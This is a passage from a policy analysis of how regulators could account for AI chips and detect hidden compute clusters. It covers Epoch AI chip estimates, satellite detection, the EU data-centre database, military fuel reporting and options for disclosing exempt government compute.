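In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine how large a hidden cluster could be, using estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI of how many AI chips the largest technology companies own. Of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million (78%) to the companies that owned them and attributed about 1.1 million more to China. The remaining 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

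Koopmanschap and Barten think that more work could trace many of these chips too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A million chips is 20 times the error in the invented case, though it covers the whole world rather than one country.

The number of untraced chips is a poor measure of how much compute governments use. Epoch AI puts these chips in an "Other" category, which it says includes smaller cloud companies, businesses that buy their own chips, and scientific bodies such as the American national laboratories. Some of the chips belong to "sovereign AI" projects, which governments outside the United States support in their national interest. Such projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies appear to own most of these projects.

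A regulator could not use these figures directly in a national total, because they show who owns the chips but not which country the chips are in. Chip makers generally record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, so some of the chips counted may not run for weeks or months. Epoch AI estimates smuggled chips separately. Its error ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of its model's results, so even if the model is right, the true number should fall outside the range about one time in ten.

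The declarations would have to use the same unit as the estimate. Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents by comparing how many 8-bit operations they can perform per second. On that measure, one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. If a ministry with 10,000 TPUv7s declared 10,000 chips without converting, the residual would be about 13,000 H100-equivalents too high, and the regulator might look for a cluster that did not exist.

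Satellite images could help a regulator investigate a large residual. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and usually needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In a test they cite, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

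If all 50,000 chips in the invented country's margin of error were at one site, satellites would therefore probably find it unless the owner had disguised it. Ten sites of 5,000 chips each would be much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten say that deliberate concealment could hide even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and they acknowledge that their detection limit is based on a single study.

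Separate reporting would also make illegal data centres easier to find. An undeclared military data centre and an illegal commercial one can look the same from above, so investigators could waste months on a legally exempt site. A cleared official with a list of exempt sites could tell investigators which suspected sites to ignore without giving them the list.

### Government clusters and rented chips

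*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) covers about 500 large AI systems, using public information. Companies' share of the systems' total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public sector's share fell below 20%. The largest company systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, compared with 1.9 for public ones, so the public share will keep falling if those rates continue.

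The public share differs from the exempt share because public systems include university clusters whose users may release models commercially, and companies own some of the chips used for exempt work. The dataset also covers only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Pilz and colleagues think the distribution is broadly representative, but they relied on publicly available sources. Public laboratories tend to announce new machines, which may make the public share look too high, while secret clusters would make it look too low.

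Some government machines are well documented. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has about 44,000 AMD chips, each roughly as fast as an Nvidia H100 in 16-bit format. At 40% utilisation, it would take about 66 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Germany's JUPITER has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation, and Britain's Isambard-AI has about 5,400. The American government has announced a much larger system at Argonne National Laboratory, Solstice, with 100,000 newer Nvidia chips.

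These machines are big enough to matter for AI thresholds but small compared with the error in an American total. Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75% of the performance in their dataset. If it also had 75% of the 20.2 million chips, it would hold about 15 million, and a 5% error would be about 750,000 chips, or 17 times the size of El Capitan. A separate total for exempt American compute would therefore help the calculation only if government use was far larger than the documented machines suggest. Such a total would be more useful in a country with fewer chips and a larger public share.

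Renting compute makes government use harder to measure. In 2013, the CIA awarded Amazon's cloud business a contract worth $600 million, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) for a proposed law on cloud computing. Epoch AI attributes rented chips to the cloud company, regardless of who uses them. It has also started estimating use, but its *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* covers only five commercial AI developers.

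If a cloud company declared all its chips as regulated and a ministry declared the ones it rented as exempt, the total would include the rented chips twice. In the invented country, counting 20,000 chips twice would make a true residual of 50,000 look like 30,000. The simplest solution would be for the owner to declare each chip once and say how many were doing exempt work. For chips that switched between customers, the owner could report hours of use instead. But a ministry might not want its cloud supplier to put those figures in an ordinary regulatory filing, so the supplier might have to send them to a cleared official.

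### The EU's data-centre database

*Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2023) already requires data centres in the EU to report their energy use, but it exempts those that exclusively serve "defence and civil protection". The industry association EUDCA explains in its guide for operators that these sites do not have to report at all.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires other operators to report every year if their computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kW. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, that is roughly 500 H100s, which would take about 19 months to reach the EU AI Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold at 40% utilisation. The 500 kW cutoff therefore covers almost any site that matters for the AI Act. Operators report the site's owner, location, power demand, and energy and water use, among other things, but not how many AI chips it has.

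The database treats commercial secrets differently from defence, because the Commission has no figures for sites used only for defence. For other sites, the Green Web Foundation's *What we've learned about the sustainability of datacentres in Europe* points out that operators still have to send the authorities information that is too sensitive to publish. The Commission and the member state keep the figures for each site confidential and publish only national and EU totals. After the Commission objected to an earlier request on grounds of commercial confidentiality, Charis Papaevangelou asked it for anonymised figures for individual sites.

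A study for the Commission shows why this matters. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) estimated that the EU had 2,199 data centres, of which 770, or 35%, had reported in the first round. The same sum can be applied to these figures:

2,199 estimated = 770 reported + exempt sites + residual

The other 1,429 data centres could be exempt, too small to report, or breaking the law. Germany had 335 reports from an estimated 456 sites, and the database does not show how many of the missing 121 served only the armed forces. Defence cannot explain most of the shortfall across the EU, since the study had no usable data from six countries, including Czechia, with an estimated 50 data centres, and Romania, with 59.

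The estimated total is also weak. It came partly from a website where data centres voluntarily submit their details, and the study could not establish how many sites were above 500 kW. About a fifth of those that reported were below that level. An exempt total would have filled one gap in the calculation, but the EU would still have had to improve its estimate and get more operators to report.

Some of the reported figures were also wrong. Simon Hinterholzer of the Borderstep Institute, who worked on the study, noted that some sites reported more energy use for their computers than for the whole building (Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*). The study's averages also look inconsistent. Installed computing power averaged 17,075 kW, but the equipment's average energy use was equivalent to a steady load of only about 1,765 kW. The medians, 1,287 kW and about 614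 kW, are much closer, so a few wrong entries probably inflated the figure for average installed power. A declaration of exempt chips could allow a similar cross-check by including both the number of chips and their electricity use.

The Commission published a revised draft of its rules on sustainability ratings for data centres in July 2026, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres*. Because these rules supplement the directive, they cannot remove its defence exemption. However, the EU could amend the directive to require each country to report the number of exempt sites and their combined power. Countries with only one such site could have their figures merged into an EU total.

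### Military fuel in greenhouse gas inventories

National greenhouse gas inventories deal with military activity differently. Countries compile them under the United Nations climate convention, using guidelines from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The guidelines give two ways to calculate carbon dioxide emissions from fuel. The first estimates a country's fuel supply by adding production and imports, then subtracting exports, fuel for international flights and voyages, and any increase in stocks. The second adds up the fuel that power stations, vehicles, homes and other users burn. The IPCC expects the two results to differ by no more than about 5%.

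Fuel that an army buys and burns at home is part of the supply total, however the government classifies it. The guidelines put military fuel use in a category for emissions "not specified elsewhere", and some countries report it there in detail. American inventories, for example, have listed military aircraft separately from commercial ones. If a government reports its army's diesel under ordinary road transport, this makes the military figure wrong without changing the national total.

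Military fuel is harder to identify when a government merges it with civilian use or marks it as confidential. Some military emissions also fall outside national totals. When countries adopted the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, they agreed to exclude emissions from multilateral operations under the UN Charter from those totals, although governments should report them separately. Emissions from fuel for international flights and voyages, including military ones, are treated similarly. These exclusions never covered armed forces' ordinary fuel use at home, although people sometimes describe them as a complete military exemption.

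As a result, nobody knows the armed forces' total emissions with much confidence. In 2022, Scientists for Global Responsibility and the Conflict and Environment Observatory estimated that militaries caused about 5.5% of global emissions, with a range of 3.3% to 7%. They had to extrapolate from the few countries with reasonable data, and they included emissions from making weapons, which countries count under industry in their national inventories.

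The two precedents differ mainly in where the exemption applies. A data centre used only for defence does not appear in the EU's database, whereas military fuel burned within a country is counted in the national total even if the separate entry for it is missing or wrong. A compute register could copy the fuel method by starting with chip makers' sales, which include chips that later go to exempt users.

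But chips are harder to track this way than fuel. A country burns most of its fuel within a year or so, so a mistake in one year's supply figures has little effect on later years' figures. A chip can run for several years, so an overestimate of sales in 2024 would still inflate the estimated stock in 2027. The regulator would also have to estimate how many chips had broken, been scrapped or been resold abroad.

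### Revealing military capacity

Defence ministries would object that rivals could infer a government's capacity from an exempt total. In the invented case, a rival could calculate that 170,000 H100-equivalents running for 90 days at 40% utilisation would perform about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and would then know the largest model that all the exempt users together could train in that time. It could also compare totals from year to year to see how fast the government was adding compute.

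Paragraph 14 of the nuclear safeguards template already requires a total for material withdrawn for military use, and the American government publishes the size and speed of El Capitan, a supercomputer used mainly to simulate nuclear weapons. An intelligence agency's cluster is more sensitive because rivals may not know that it exists. A single total for defence, intelligence and research would hide such a cluster better than separate figures, but legislators would learn less about each category.

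A government could also limit who sees the exact number:

| Form of disclosure | What a rival could learn | What oversight would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Exact total, published at once | Current exempt capacity | Nothing |
| Range of 150,000 to 200,000, published at once | Approximate capacity | The residual could be as high as 100,000 instead of 80,000 |
| Exact total, published after two years | Past capacity and the rate of growth | The public could not check the current position |
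| Exact total for a cleared auditor only | Very little, unless the auditor publishes too much | The public would have to trust the auditor |
| Exact total for legislators only | Nothing, unless it leaks | The public and other countries could not do the sum |

Estonia provided figures for three data centres in the EU's data-centre database as ranges, so the study for the Commission left them out. A regulator can still use ranges if it plans for them, but the width of a range adds directly to the uncertainty in the residual.

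Delaying publication protects a growing programme fairly well. The largest public systems in Pilz and colleagues' data grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, so a programme growing at that rate would be 3.6 times its published size if the figure came out two years late. But a company could train and release several models in those two years, so delayed publication would work best alongside immediate reporting to someone with clearance.

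An auditor would need to be careful about publishing the residual. If the estimate of 1,000,000 chips and the regulated total of 800,000 were public, anyone could use a residual of 30,000 to work out that the exempt total was 170,000. The auditor could instead publish only an upper limit for the residual, such as 100,000. This would reassure the public that most chips were accounted for without disclosing the ministry's share.

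Many governments would find reporting only to legislators the easiest option to accept, since some legislative committees already receive classified budgets. The committee would need all the figures in the sum, including the independent estimate, because it could not tell from the exempt total alone whether anything was missing. Reporting to legislators would help domestic oversight but would not reassure other countries.

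### Relabelling and false confidence

If exempt chips were reported in a separate column, companies could hide regulated chips by listing them there. A company could sign a small defence contract, describe a whole cluster as exempt and use most of it for a commercial model. The declared total would still match the actual number of chips, so checking it would not reveal the deception.

The company could make the same claim today without filing anything, which weakens this objection. Under separate reporting, it would have to state a specific false number of chips. If the ministry also had to confirm that number, the deception could still work, but only with the ministry's help, as in the example of the 40,000 hidden chips.

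Auditors with security clearance could reduce this risk by comparing the exempt total with purchase orders, cloud contracts and electricity bills, then counting the chips at a few randomly chosen sites. The high-security computing facilities planned under NSPM-11 would be a good place to start, because officials will have to record what they install there. Auditors could use the technical checks proposed for international agreements at sites where they also needed to know what the chips were doing.

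Legislators could also investigate changes over time. Suppose the exempt total rose from 170,000 to 230,000 in a year. At the earlier price of $40,000 for each installed H100, the extra 60,000 would cost $2.4 billion. If the defence and research budgets had not grown by anything like that amount, a legislator could ask who had paid. Rented chips would cost less at first, but the contracts should still appear in the accounts.

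The harder problem is that a minister could present a residual of 30,000 chips as proof that no one was secretly training a dangerous model, even though as many as 80,000 could be missing. Those 80,000 chips could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. The sum also does not show how the 970,000 declared chips were used.

The regulator could make such claims harder by publishing the largest possible residual instead of the central figure, along with how much training it would allow. In the invented country, the regulator would then announce that up to 80,000 chips might be undeclared, enough to pass the American threshold in about 36 days. That would be less reassuring than a residual of 30,000, but it would better help legislators decide whether to pay for more inspections.
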